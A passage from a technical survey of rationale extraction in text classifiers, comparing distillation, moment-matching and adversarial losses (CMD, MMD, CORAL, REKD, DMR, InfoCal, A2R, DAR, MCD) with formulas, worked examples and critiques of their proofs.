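Forward KL seems the better choice for an explanation, because 74.5% is the teacher's average output for reviews with this rationale, and 90.9% would overstate how strongly "pretty gross" supports the prediction. However, the average covers only reviews that this selector reduces to those words, so soft targets still have the problem that Liu and colleagues described for labels.

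The experimental evidence comes from language models. When *Distillation Scaling Laws* trained a 546-million-parameter student from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher, the student's cross-entropy on the data was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence in the same way as forward KL, so some of forward KL's advantage comes from the choice of measure.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* uses Jensen-Shannon divergence in its own rationale method, A2R. A2R has one predictor for the rationale and another for the full text weighted by the selector's attention, and it trains the two together to agree. Plain cross-entropy would be a poor choice here because the target's entropy also changes during training, so the model could lower the loss just by making the target more certain. The paper's stated reason for using Jensen-Shannon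 is that it matches the scale and gradient behaviour of the other loss terms.

*DRIFT* (2026), a method for training language models, favours Jensen-Shannon partly because its training signal is bounded. But for class probabilities, forward KL's gradient with respect to the logits is also bounded, because it equals the predictor's probability minus the teacher's. When the predictor is confidently wrong, as in the last row of the table, Jensen-Shannon's gradient is only about 0.003, compared with 0.8 for forward KL. In A2R, the label loss would still correct such a predictor.

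### Copying the choice of words as well

Dai and Goebel's method, REKD (Rationale Extraction with Knowledge Distillation), uses a teacher that is itself a select-then-predict model, built from larger networks than the student. They argue that small networks have particular trouble learning to select and predict at the same time, a problem much like interlocking. A teacher that has already learned both can guide the student.

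They first train the teacher in the ordinary way. The student then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RE}} + (1-\alpha)\Big[\lambda_R \sum_l \text{KL}\big(s_l^{T} \,\|\, s_l^{S}\big) + \tau^2\, \text{KL}\big(\hat y^{T} \,\|\, \hat y^{S}\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RE}}$ consists of the student's own label loss and length penalty. The first term in the square brackets compares the keep and drop values of the teacher ($T$) and student ($S$) for each token $l$, and the second compares their class probabilities. The weights are $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda_R = 0.5$. Each network predicts from its own rationale, so the teacher's class probabilities may depend on words that the student has dropped.

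The temperature $\tau$ applies to both comparisons and falls exponentially from 5 to 0.1, passing 1 about 41% of the way through training. This makes the student's targets for which words matter firmer over time. If we ignore the random noise of the Gumbel-softmax method, a teacher that would keep a token with 95% probability gives a target of 64% at the start and practically 100% at the end.

The gradient for copying predictions shrinks as the temperature $\tau$ falls during training. It equals $\tau$ times the difference between the two probabilities, so at the final temperature it is at most a tenth of the largest possible difference. Dai and Goebel leave the factor $\tau^2$ out of the comparison of word choices because it would make the gradient of that comparison vanish.

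The REKD experiments used IMDB movie reviews and two collections of small images, CIFAR 10 and CIFAR 100 (with its 20 broad classes). The selector picks from 196 square patches in each image. Rationales covered about 10% of the text or 15% of the patches. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| Data | Student | Whole input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, REKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
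| IMDB | BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR 10 | ViT Small | 0.981 | 0.889 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR 10 | ViT Tiny | 0.968 | 0.797 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR 100 | ViT Small | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR 100 | ViT Tiny | 0.903 | 0.645 | 0.777 |

ViT is a vision transformer, an image network similar in design to BERT. The gains are largest where the small models had lost most by using only part of the input. On IMDB, the students trained with REKD even beat the same networks trained on whole reviews. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain strong patterns that the whole-review networks had missed. But those networks had no teacher, so a fairer comparison would also distil a full-text BERT Base into them.

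In further runs on CIFAR 10, copying only the teacher's word choices, or here its choice of patches, gave 0.967 for ViT Small and 0.930 for ViT Tiny, nearly the full improvement. Copying only its predictions gave 0.702 and 0.65, far below the results with no teacher. Dai and Goebel had expected word choices to matter more, but they don't explain why copying predictions alone does harm. Strong guidance for the predictor alone may make interlocking more likely. The result shows that adding a teacher's predictions can make a rationale model worse, but it does not refute DMR, which has a different kind of teacher and no falling temperature, and whose ablation on beer reviews favours output matching.

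All these numbers measure accuracy at a fixed rationale length. The student's selections are therefore useful for predicting the label, but they may not explain how it reached its prediction. A model that signals the class with hyphens would also score well. Dai and Goebel argue that copying a teacher's choices gives the student less freedom to develop such a code. That is plausible if the teacher doesn't use a code, but if it does, the student learns it. They acknowledge that someone has to validate the teacher first.

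They also describe REKD as, to their knowledge, the first use of knowledge distillation in rationale extraction. DMR had used distillation for its output loss five years earlier, citing Hinton and colleagues, but it does not appear in their reference list. Huang and colleagues cite INVASE, a feature-selection method from 2019, as an earlier use of distillation for a similar purpose. The loss itself goes back at least to the 2018 objective of L2X. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) writes out that objective, which is DMR's output loss with the sign reversed and the finished model in place of the teacher. Jain and colleagues had also trained a selector on another model's word choices in 2020, using the words with the highest attention scores in a trained BERT. REKD's contribution is to use a rationale extractor as the teacher and to have the student copy the teacher's word choices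 while still learning from the labels.

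## Matching the statistics of hidden features

With two classes, the predictor's output is a single free number, and many different computations can produce the same value, such as 97%. DMR therefore also compares hidden features, the values that the predictor computes just before the class probabilities. Huang and colleagues argue that these features reflect how the network processes the text more directly than the probabilities do.

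The paper's example of hidden features is the output of a max-pooling layer. The predictor computes a list of feature values for each token, and max-pooling keeps the largest value of each feature across all tokens. Every text becomes one vector of the same length, whether it has 145 words or four. For each review in a batch, the predictor runs once on the whole review and once on its rationale. The feature loss then compares the two sets of vectors.

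The class probabilities depend only on these features, so if the predictor computed identical features for the full text and the rationale, it would also give them identical probabilities. But DMR only makes the batch statistics of the features similar, which is a much weaker condition.

### The central moment discrepancy

DMR's feature loss is the central moment discrepancy (CMD), which Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*. They designed it for domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from labelled reviews of books, say, and then has to classify reviews of kitchen appliances without any labels for them. The classifier transfers better if its hidden features have similar distributions for both kinds of review. DMR puts full texts and rationales in the place of the two domains:

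$$l_{\text{fm}} = \|E_x - E_z\|_2 + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \|C_k^x - C_k^z\|_2$$

$E_x$ is the average feature vector of the full texts in the batch, and $E_z$ is the average for the rationales. $C_k$ is the $k$-th central moment, the average of $(f - E)^k$ computed separately for each feature $f$. The second central moment is the variance, the third reflects how lopsided the values are, and the fourth is related to how often extreme values occur.

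The formula assumes features between 0 and 1, such as the outputs of a sigmoid function. For features between $a$ and $b$, the original definition divides the term of order $k$ by $(b-a)^k$. Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the divisors run from 2 for the means to 32 for the fifth moments. Without these divisors, the higher moments would get far too much weight.

Take one feature and two reviews. The feature is 0.2 and 0.8 on the full texts, and 0.4 and 0.6 on the rationales.

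| Statistic | Full texts | Rationales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second central moment | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.0081 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is 0.088, and most of it comes from the variance. Zellinger and colleagues prove an upper bound on each term that shrinks as the order rises. For one feature, the bound is 0.55 at order two and 0.17 at order five. As a rule of thumb, they stop at order five. On Amazon product reviews, stopping at three, four, six or seven changed the accuracy by less than 0.5%, while stopping at one or two often lowered it.

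Zellinger, Moser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment*, explain why it helps to subtract the mean before taking powers. If the rationale values were 0.3 and 0.9, each 0.1 above its full-text value, CMD would be 0.1. Without the subtraction, the averages of $f^2$, $f^3$, $f^4$ and $f^5$ would also differ, and the total would be 0.59. The same small shift would count almost six times as much, which could make training unstable.

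### Batches and individual reviews

Suppose the rationale values are 0.8 for the review whose full-text value is 0.2, and 0.2 for the review whose full-text value is 0.8. The loss is zero because CMD compares the mean and central moments of whole batches, which are the same for the rationales and the full texts, and doesn't compare each review with its own rationale. If this feature determined the class, the predictor would put each review and its rationale in opposite classes.

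No other loss in DMR covers full-text predictions, so the predictor could in principle misclassify every full review even with a feature loss of zero. This is unlikely because the full text contains the words of the rationale.

In some architectures, if the full text and the rationale have equal average features, their features must also be equal in every review. Suppose a network computes each token's features from that token alone, gives masked tokens the lowest possible values, and takes each feature's maximum over the tokens. Extra words then can't lower the maximum, so a full-text feature is never below the rationale's, and equal averages imply equal values in every review. Recurrent networks and transformers lack this guarantee because each token's features depend on the other tokens.

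CMD as DMR uses it also misses correlations between features. Suppose two features are both 0.2 on one full text and both 0.8 on the other, while on the rationales they are 0.2 and 0.8 for the first review and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second. The features rise together on the full texts and move in opposite directions on the rationales, but the loss is zero because each feature still takes the values 0.2 and 0.8. The full definition of CMD includes products of different features, of every order, and Zellinger and colleagues prove that it is zero only for identical distributions. In practice they leave these products out to reduce computation, since 100 features have about 92 million products of order five. They point out that, when features depend on each other, the remaining terms can only match the distribution of each feature separately.

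In domain adaptation there is little choice but to compare whole sets, because no book review corresponds to a particular kitchen review. Every rationale, though, comes from a known full text, so one could compare them in pairs:

$$l_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|f_i^x - f_i^z\|_2^2$$

Here $f_i^x$ and $f_i^z$ are the features of review $i$ and of its rationale. This distance is 0.04 in the first example and 0.36 for the reversed values. It is zero only if every review has the same features as its own rationale, in which case the predictor's probabilities for the two also match.

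The paired distance is also harder to satisfy. If the selector reduces two reviews to "pretty gross", their full texts must have the same features, however else the reviews differ. CMD allows a review's features to differ from its rationale's, as long as the differences cancel out over the batch. But a rationale is meant to explain one prediction, so the paired distance seems the more natural choice. Huang and colleagues compare CMD only with other batch-level losses.

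CMD is stricter with small batches. In a batch of one review, the mean is the feature vector itself and the central moments are all zero, so CMD becomes the distance between the review's features and its rationale's. With up to five reviews, a loss of zero means that each feature takes the same values on the rationales as on the full texts, though possibly in a different order. With more than five, the loss can be zero even when the values differ.

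Large batches are useful in domain adaptation because they reduce sampling noise. For a feature with a standard deviation of 0.3, the means of two independent batches of eight differ by about 0.12 on average even if both come from the same distribution. With 128 examples per batch, the size Sun and Saenko (2016) used in *Deep CORAL*, the difference is about 0.03. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) confirms that the CMD estimate converges to the true value as the samples grow. In DMR, both sets of features come from the same reviews, so if every rationale reproduced its review's features, the loss would be zero at any batch size. Sampling noise is therefore a weaker reason to use large batches in DMR.

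The value of the loss also depends on the scale of the features. If the predictor halves all its features and doubles the weights of its last layer, its probabilities stay the same, but the loss in the first example falls from 0.088 to 0.021. Sun and Saenko warn of the extreme case, in which a network maps all inputs to one point and gets a loss of zero. They rely on the classification loss to prevent this. Anyone who monitors the feature loss during training should therefore also monitor the spread of the features.

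### Maximum mean discrepancy and CORAL

Two other distances were in common use for domain adaptation when Huang and colleagues chose CMD. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares individual vectors through a similarity function called a kernel, usually the Gaussian kernel $k(u,v) = \exp(-\beta\|u-v\|^2)$. This is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is

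$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(f^x, f^x)} - 2\,\overline{k(f^x, f^z)} + \overline{k(f^z, f^z)}$$

where each bar stands for an average over all pairs of vectors. As *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) explains, the Gaussian kernel covers statistics of every order. It works on whole vectors, so it also picks up correlations between features.

Sun and Saenko's CORAL compares covariance matrices. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, divided by $4d^2$ for $d$ features. This captures correlations but doesn't include the means. It also leaves out statistics above the second order, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges.

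The table gives the value of each distance for the examples above. Each row has two reviews, and the last row has two features per review.

| Full texts | Rationales | CMD | MMD² ($\beta = 1.2$) | CORAL | Paired distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.088 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.01 |
| (0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.123 | 0.016 | 0.36 |

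The columns use different scales, so only their zeros are comparable. All three batch-level distances miss the reversal in the second row. MMD detects every other difference, so in theory it is the best of the three.

MMD's weakness is that it depends heavily on the kernel parameter $\beta$. For the first row, MMD² is 0.000002 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.48 with $\beta = 10$. Zellinger and colleagues tried ten values in this range for their comparison and report that MMD wasn't competitive without the search. Over twelve transfers between product categories, the average accuracy was 75.2% without matching, 78.1% with MMD and 79.8% with CMD.

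Huang and colleagues tried all three losses in DMR. These are the F1 scores against human-marked words in beer reviews, with rationales of about 10% to 12% of the text:

| Feature loss | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMD | 64.7 | 54.3 | 51.7 |
| MMD | 62.9 | 42.4 | 41.0 |
| CORAL | 61.9 | 51.6 | 42.0 |

CMD is best on all three aspects, by about 2 to 10 points. For palate, MMD and CORAL did worse than the design DMR builds on, which has no matching loss and an F1 of 50.9 in its original paper. A poorly chosen feature loss may therefore give worse results than using none.

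It is less clear why CMD scores highest. It is the only one of the three that ignores correlations, so matching correlations can't be essential for a good F1. An unsuitable $\beta$ may have lowered MMD's score. The comparison also gives only one score per setting and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. A higher F1 doesn't show that the features matched better.

### Matching with a discriminator

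In *Learning from the Best*, Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) train a network to distinguish the two sets of features instead of choosing statistics in advance. They argue that a label gives the selector too little information, and illustrate this with a theft case. The predictor gives theft a probability of 99% when the rationale includes the words about stealing a phone, and 64% when the selector misses them. The lower probability doesn't indicate which words are missing.

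Their method, InfoCal, adds two networks to the selector and predictor. A guide reads the full text and computes a feature vector $f^g$ from it, while the predictor computes a vector $f^z$ from the rationale. A discriminator $D$ receives one of these vectors and estimates the probability that it came from the guide. The losses are

$$L_D = -\log D(f^g) + \log D(f^z), \qquad L_G = -\log D(f^z)$$

Training alternates between lowering $L_D$, which trains the discriminator to distinguish the vectors, and lowering $L_G$ together with the label losses, which trains the selector and predictor to produce vectors that the discriminator classifies as the guide's. (The second term of $L_D$ can fall without limit as $D(f^z)$ approaches zero. The standard version, $-\log(1 - D(f^z))$, avoids this.) A further penalty limits how much information the guide's vector carries about the text, so that the predictor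 doesn't have to imitate details irrelevant to the label. Another term uses a language model to favour fluent phrases.

The guide resembles DMR's teacher, but it trains at the same time as the other networks, so the target keeps changing. The features also come from two networks instead of one. Two networks can store the same information in different ways, so their features would not normally be comparable. InfoCal deals with this by giving the guide and predictor a shared last layer, so that equal vectors lead to equal class probabilities.

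A discriminator can in principle learn any difference between the two distributions, including correlations. But it receives single vectors without the reviews they came from, so if two negative reviews swapped vectors, neither the discriminator nor the label losses would detect it. Sha and colleagues hope that the difference between the two models will indicate which words the selector missed. With this loss, the difference indicates what the selector misses in reviews in general more than what it missed in any particular review.

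Sha and colleagues report these F1 scores on beer reviews:

| Version | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full InfoCal | 84.0 | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| Without the adversarial part | 79.9 | 50.5 | 65.2 |
| Without the language-model term | 65.0 | 47.1 | 60.4 |

The adversarial part helps on every aspect, almost entirely by raising recall, though the language-model term helps more. For aroma, recall rises from 34.5% to 45.6% and precision from 94.3% to 95.6%, with 7% of the tokens selected in both cases. These numbers are hard to reconcile because, if the scores pool all tokens, recall equals precision times the selected share divided by the marked share. The full model would then have to select about 30% more tokens, which is more than rounding to 7% can account for. Averaging over reviews might explain the discrepancy, but part of the gain may come from longer rationales.

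The scores are not comparable with DMR's because Sha and colleagues predict numerical ratings and chose which version of each model to keep by its recall on human-marked development reviews. This selection favours agreement with people in every row of the table.

InfoCal was also tested on Chinese criminal cases. On the smaller of two collections, with 14% of the text selected, removing the adversarial part lowered accuracy in predicting the charge only from 84.9% to 84.5%. Six students rated the full model's rationales as more complete than those of an older method (3.89 against 3.26 out of 5). They didn't rate the version without the adversarial part, so we can't tell from the ratings how much that part contributed.

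Adversarial training also has practical drawbacks. Zellinger and colleagues object that it needs an extra classifier with its own settings, and that the usual way of training against that classifier can be unstable.

### Similar features with different predictions

Predictions may change even when the features match closely for every input. Suppose the predictor's logit for the negative class is 20 times the first feature and doesn't depend on the second, while the logit for the positive class stays fixed. If the classes start out equally likely, an error of 0.1 in the first feature raises the probability of negative from 50% to 88%. CMD and the paired distance penalise the same error in the second feature equally, although it has no effect on the prediction.

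In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem in image classifiers. Their method explains a classifier through concepts, such as fur or ears, which are recurring patterns in the classifier's hidden features. It puts the features of $n$ images into a matrix $A$ and approximates $A$ by a product $UW^\top$. The columns of $W$ are the concepts (25 in their experiments), and $U$ contains the amount of each concept in each image. Earlier methods, including CRAFT and ICE, choose $U$ and $W$ only to reconstruct $A$ as closely as possible.

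Bhusal and colleagues took images that the classifier had labelled correctly and ran its last layer on the reconstructed features. With CRAFT, only 40% of the images of trains still got the right label. For some other classes the labels survived, but the probabilities had shifted considerably. FACE adds a term for the predictions:

$$\min_{U,\,W \ge 0} \; \tfrac12\|A - UW^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^\top)\big)$$

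$h$ is the classifier's last layer, followed by the conversion to probabilities. With two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the results were:

| Method | ResNet-34: reconstruction error | ResNet-34: KL divergence | MobileNetV2: reconstruction error | MobileNetV2: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.117 | 0.469 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.191 | 0.400 |
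| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.221 |

ICE reconstructs the features best but preserves the predictions worst on both networks. FACE's low divergence is expected, because its training minimises that divergence directly. A deletion test, which removes the most important concepts first and measures how fast accuracy falls, gives more independent evidence. A higher score means a faster fall, and on ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484.

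A small divergence also limits how far the probabilities can move. Bhusal and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, which states that the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. An average divergence of 0.22 therefore means that each class's probability changes by at most 33 percentage points on average, which is still a loose guarantee. On CelebA, a face dataset with only four classes in these experiments, FACE reached a divergence of about 0.02, which lowers the limit to 10 points.

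The equivalent term for rationales would be the KL divergence between the predictor's outputs on the full text and on the rationale. DMR has no such term, and adding one would also require training the predictor to classify full texts.

Matching predictions alone is not enough either. On the photograph datasets ImageNet and COCO, even a very small weight on the KL term improved FACE's deletion scores, but weights of 1,000 or more made them drop sharply. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that emphasizing the predictions this strongly makes the reconstruction of the features worse.

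## Choosing which network the matching loss trains

A matching loss depends on both the selector, which chooses the words in the rationale, and the predictor, which computes an output from them. When the outputs for the rationale and the full text differ, training can change which words the selector keeps or how the predictor responds to them. Programmers decide which network changes by choosing where the gradient stops. Treating the selector's mask as a constant trains only the predictor, while freezing the predictor's weights but letting the gradient pass through them trains only the selector.

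DMR's matching losses train only the predictor. Two methods from 2023 send the signal from full texts to the selector instead: DAR (Discriminatively Aligned Rationalization), by Liu and colleagues, and MCD (Minimum Conditional Dependence), from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*. The table also includes A2R, FR and the basic design, which Dai and Goebel still build on in 2026. The table omits the penalties on length and continuity because they concern only the selector.

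| Method | Losses that train the selector | Losses that train the predictor | Network that learns from full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | Label loss on the rationale | Label loss on the rationale | Only the selector |
| DMR | Label loss on the rationale | Label loss on the rationale, feature loss, output loss | Separate teacher, trained first and then fixed |
| A2R | Label loss on softly weighted text, divergence between two predictors | Label loss on the rationale, divergence between two predictors | Second predictor, trained at the same time |
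| FR | Label loss on the rationale | Label loss on the rationale | Encoder shared by selector and predictor |
| DAR | Label loss on the rationale, once through the predictor and once through a fixed teacher | Label loss on the rationale | Separate teacher, trained first and then fixed |
| MCD | KL divergence between the predictions from full text and rationale | Label loss on rationales and on full texts | The predictor itself |

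### Matching losses that stop at the predictor

After training the teacher, Huang and colleagues train the selector and predictor together, each with its own objective:

$$\min_{\text{predictor}}\; l_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_3\, l_{\text{fm}} + \lambda_4\, l_{\text{om}} \qquad\qquad \min_{\text{selector}}\; l_{\text{cls}} + \Omega(z)$$

$l_{\text{cls}}$ is the label loss, $l_{\text{fm}}$ the feature loss, $l_{\text{om}}$ the output loss, and $\Omega$ the penalties on length and continuity. No gradient from either matching loss reaches the selector. Huang and colleagues argue that the selector benefits anyway, because they evaluate the selected words, which can improve only if the selector does. This argument relies on the results and does not explain how the benefit comes about.

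When the matching loss trains the predictor, it probably affects the selector through the label loss. The gradient of the label loss reaches the selector through the predictor's weights, so changing those weights changes which words the selector is trained to keep. Suppose every review contains a hyphen, half the reviews are negative, and the selector keeps the hyphen only in those. Suppose also that one of the predictor's features is 1 when a hyphen is present and 0 otherwise. The feature is always 1 on the full texts and averages 0.5 on the rationales. The central moment discrepancy is then 0.81, and the predictor can lower it by weakening the feature. Using hyphens to signal the label then does less to reduce the label loss.

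The predictor can also avoid this pressure by rescaling. Shrinking a feature and increasing its weight in the last layer lowers the discrepancy without changing the predictions or the selector's gradient. The selector could remove the discrepancy completely by keeping the hyphen in every review, but the feature loss doesn't train the selector. If it did, the easiest way for the selector to match the full text would be to keep more of it, and the length penalty would have to work against the matching loss.

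An indirect correction may also come too late. *FR* reports that in the basic design the predictor learns much faster than the selector, so it can adapt to poor rationales before the selector improves. Agreement with annotators was usually better when the predictor had the lower learning rate, and best when its rate was about a fifth of the selector's. The paper concludes that even a well-regularised predictor doesn't immediately produce a good selector.

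### One encoder for both networks

FR's own remedy is to run a single recurrent encoder twice on each review, without adding a matching loss. On the full text, the encoder produces features for each token, which a linear layer turns into the probability of keeping that token. On the rationale, it produces features that max-pooling and another linear layer turn into class probabilities. The objective is the ordinary label loss plus the two penalties, but both uses of the encoder update the same weights. The predictor therefore learns something from full texts through the encoder, although it never classifies one.

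The paper also offers a proof that sharing the encoder prevents degeneration. It calls a token uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the probability of the label unchanged. Theorem 1 states that, at the optimum, the predictor gives the same output for all rationales made up only of such tokens. Selecting a hyphen in negative reviews and a comma in positive ones could then no longer signal the class.

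The proof relies on two invalid inferences. The first is that the selector must keep the same words after an uninformative token is inserted, because the prediction should not change. But different words can lead to the same prediction. The second is that the encoder must therefore give those words the same features as before, but a linear layer can give the same score to different feature vectors. A flexible enough encoder could still encode the class of the full text in the choice of punctuation and then predict the class from that punctuation. Sharing weights may make such a code harder to learn, which would fit FR's good results on reviews, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

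### Interlocking and softly weighted text

A2R targets interlocking, in which the selector and predictor keep each other stuck on a poor choice of words. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* shows how easily this happens in a two-sentence example. The loss is 1 or 2 when both networks specialise in the same sentence and 10 or 20 when they don't.

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the selector picks the first sentence, which is the more informative one. The expected loss is $\pi + 20(1-\pi)$ with a predictor specialised in the first sentence and $10\pi + 2(1-\pi)$ with one specialised in the second. If the predictor always adapts to the selector, the smaller of the two applies:

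$$L(\pi) = \min(20 - 19\pi,\; 2 + 8\pi)$$

This rises from 2 at $\pi = 0$ to about 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$ and then falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. A selector that starts by picking each sentence half the time therefore moves towards the worse sentence. The general theorem uses the same reasoning. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the selector's probabilities, so the minimum loss over predictors is concave in those probabilities.

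Attention avoids the abrupt choice by giving each sentence a weight and letting the predictor use all of them, so the predictor keeps learning about both. The paper proves that the resulting loss is convex in the weights under certain conditions, one of which is that the loss is strongly convex in the weights for every setting of the predictor's parameters. That is a demanding assumption for a neural network. The weights may also be a misleading explanation. In the paper's illustration, the lowest loss occurs when the worse sentence has the larger weight, because the predictor can still use both.

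A2R combines the two. The selector outputs attention weights $\alpha$, and the tokens or sentences with the largest weights form the rationale. One predictor receives the rationale and another the text weighted by $\alpha$. Their objectives are

$$\min_{\text{rationale predictor}} L_r + \lambda\,\text{JS} \qquad\qquad \min_{\text{selector, attention predictor}} L_a + \lambda\,\text{JS}$$

$L_r$ and $L_a$ are the label losses of the two predictors, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their outputs. No gradient flows from the rationale predictor to the selector, so the divergence trains the selector only through the attention predictor. The selector therefore gets no direct training signal about how a different rationale would change the rationale predictor's output. In the experiments, the two predictors shared a recurrent encoder and had separate output layers. Of the two predictors,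 only the rationale predictor is used after training.

The target in A2R also depends on the selector. If nearly all the attention falls on the second sentence, both predictors receive practically the same input, so their outputs can match perfectly even if that sentence is a bad choice. The attention predictor's label loss then has to shift the selection towards the first sentence.

To test this, the paper trained the rationale predictor for 20 epochs on first sentences alone, which usually describe appearance, and then trained the whole model to judge another aspect. For aroma, the basic design then picked the first sentence in 80.5% of test reviews and A2R in 41.5%. For palate, the figures were 100% and 97.0%. Setting $\lambda = 0$, which trains the selector by attention alone, still gave 97.3% for palate, although in theory attention shouldn't interlock. The paper suggests that the heavily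 pretrained predictor may have had almost no gradient left. So concavity explains some of the failures but probably not all.

The value of $\lambda$ mattered less. The paper used 1, and values from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, so that attention could reach a good region before matching began, gave slightly worse results in almost every setting.

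### DAR and the fixed teacher

DAR trains a classifier on full texts, fixes its weights, and then runs it on the rationale. With $t$ for this teacher and $p$ for the predictor, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{selector},\,\text{predictor}} \; \text{CE}\big(y,\, p(z)\big) + \text{CE}\big(y,\, t(z)\big) + \Omega$$

where $z$ is the masked text and CE the cross-entropy. Only the selector can lower the second term. DMR uses its teacher the other way round, running it on the full review and training the predictor on its output. DAR's arrangement makes a hyphen code more expensive, because a classifier trained on full reviews has no reason to treat a hyphen as negative.

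DAR compares the teacher's output on the rationale with the label rather than with the teacher's output on the full text, so it is not quite a matching method. Suppose the teacher reads the full text of a negative review and gives the negative label a probability of 80%. One possible rationale also yields 80%, and another yields 97%. DAR's loss favors the second, at 0.03 against 0.22, although the first reproduces the teacher's prediction. A version that explains the teacher would replace the label with the teacher's full-text probabilities, which is close to what DiffMask does for a model that is already trained.

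A fixed teacher also helps against interlocking but doesn't always prevent it. Its loss for each sentence doesn't change during training, so it adds a linear term to the selector's objective. If the teacher's losses in the two-sentence example are 1 and 2, the objective for $\pi$ below 2/3 is $4 + 7\pi$, which still favours the worse sentence. The gap between the teacher's losses would have to exceed 8 to reverse the slope. DAR did escape from a predictor pretrained on first sentences, even for palate, so the losses in real models are probably less extreme than in the example.

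Liu and colleagues justify DAR partly by objecting that the extra modules in DMR and A2R train from scratch alongside the selector and may therefore pick up its errors. This is true of A2R's attention predictor, but Huang and colleagues train DMR's teacher before the selector and leave it unchanged afterwards. *FR*, which has the same first author as the DAR paper, correctly describes DMR's teacher as pretrained on full texts. The real difference between DMR and DAR is that DAR's teacher trains the selector.

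Their other objection is that aligning the outputs of two separate predictors does not ensure that their inputs align. This is a good point, since DMR's teacher and predictor can give the same output because of different words. But they overlook DMR's feature loss, which runs one predictor on both the full text and the rationale. The objection also applies to DAR. A teacher that relied on "swamp water" in the full review may also classify "no lacing" correctly, in which case DAR would accept "no lacing" as the rationale.

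### Whether DAR's predictor must work on full texts

DAR's Theorem 1 concerns an ideal case in which all three training problems reach their optimum: the teacher on full texts, the teacher on rationales, and the predictor on rationales. According to the proof, this gives

$$t(X) = P(Y\mid X), \qquad t(Z) = P(Y\mid X), \qquad p(Z) = P(Y\mid X)$$

The theorem then concludes that $p(Z) = P(Y\mid X) = p(X)$, meaning that the predictor also gives the right output for the full text.

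The equation for $t(X)$ is standard. Cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities, and a flexible enough classifier with enough data can reach that minimum.

The equations for $t(Z)$ and $p(Z)$ also require that a rationale short enough to satisfy the length penalty can support the full-text probabilities. Liu and colleagues state in their Lemma 1 that the label is in general at least as uncertain given the rationale as given the full text. If two reviews with different full-text probabilities have the same rationale, no classifier that sees only the rationale can match both. Training may then reach the lowest achievable loss without satisfying either equation.

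The conclusion about $p(X)$ does not follow. None of the three equations includes the predictor's output on a full text, because training never runs it on one. A predictor could be correct whenever no more than a fifth of the words remain, and answer "positive" for anything longer. If the selector always keeps less than a fifth, this predictor has the same training loss as one that also works on full reviews. All the conditions of the theorem can hold for it even though the conclusion is false. The argument does show that the *teacher* gives matching outputs for the full text and the rationale, which is a weaker result.

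Real predictors come close to this counterexample. Liu and colleagues trained the basic design on hotel reviews and then gave its predictor the full texts. The predictor had done well on rationales for cleanliness and service, but on full texts it classified every review as negative for cleanliness and recognised only 1% of the positive reviews for service. For location, it still recognised 66.4%. They also trained five versions with different settings, and better accuracy on full texts went with better agreement with annotators.

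By contrast, DAR's predictor classified full texts well for most aspects without having trained on any, which supports DAR as a practical method. The predictor probably learns something from rationales with ordinary sentiment words that carries over to whole reviews. But this is an experimental finding about these networks and datasets, and a theorem would need an explicit assumption about how the predictor generalises.

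Liu and colleagues' explanation of why the basic design fails on full texts has a similar gap. Their Lemma 2 proves that averaging a model's predictions can't increase their divergence from the truth, and they infer that rationales are easier to fit than full texts. But the lemma is about the average of the full-text predictions over all reviews with a given rationale, which is a different quantity from the predictor's output when it receives only the rationale. So the lemma doesn't prove that short inputs are easier to fit, though they may well be.

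### MCD and the remarks about taste

MCD is meant for data like the raw beer reviews, where ratings are correlated, so a model that predicts the smell rating can pick remarks about taste. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* illustrates this with four yes-or-no variables. A brand is good or bad with equal probability. The remarks about smell and the remarks about taste each agree with the brand's quality 90% of the time. The smell rating agrees with the remarks about smell 90% of the time.

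If the taste is good, the brand is good with a probability of 90%, and the remarks about smell are therefore positive with a probability of

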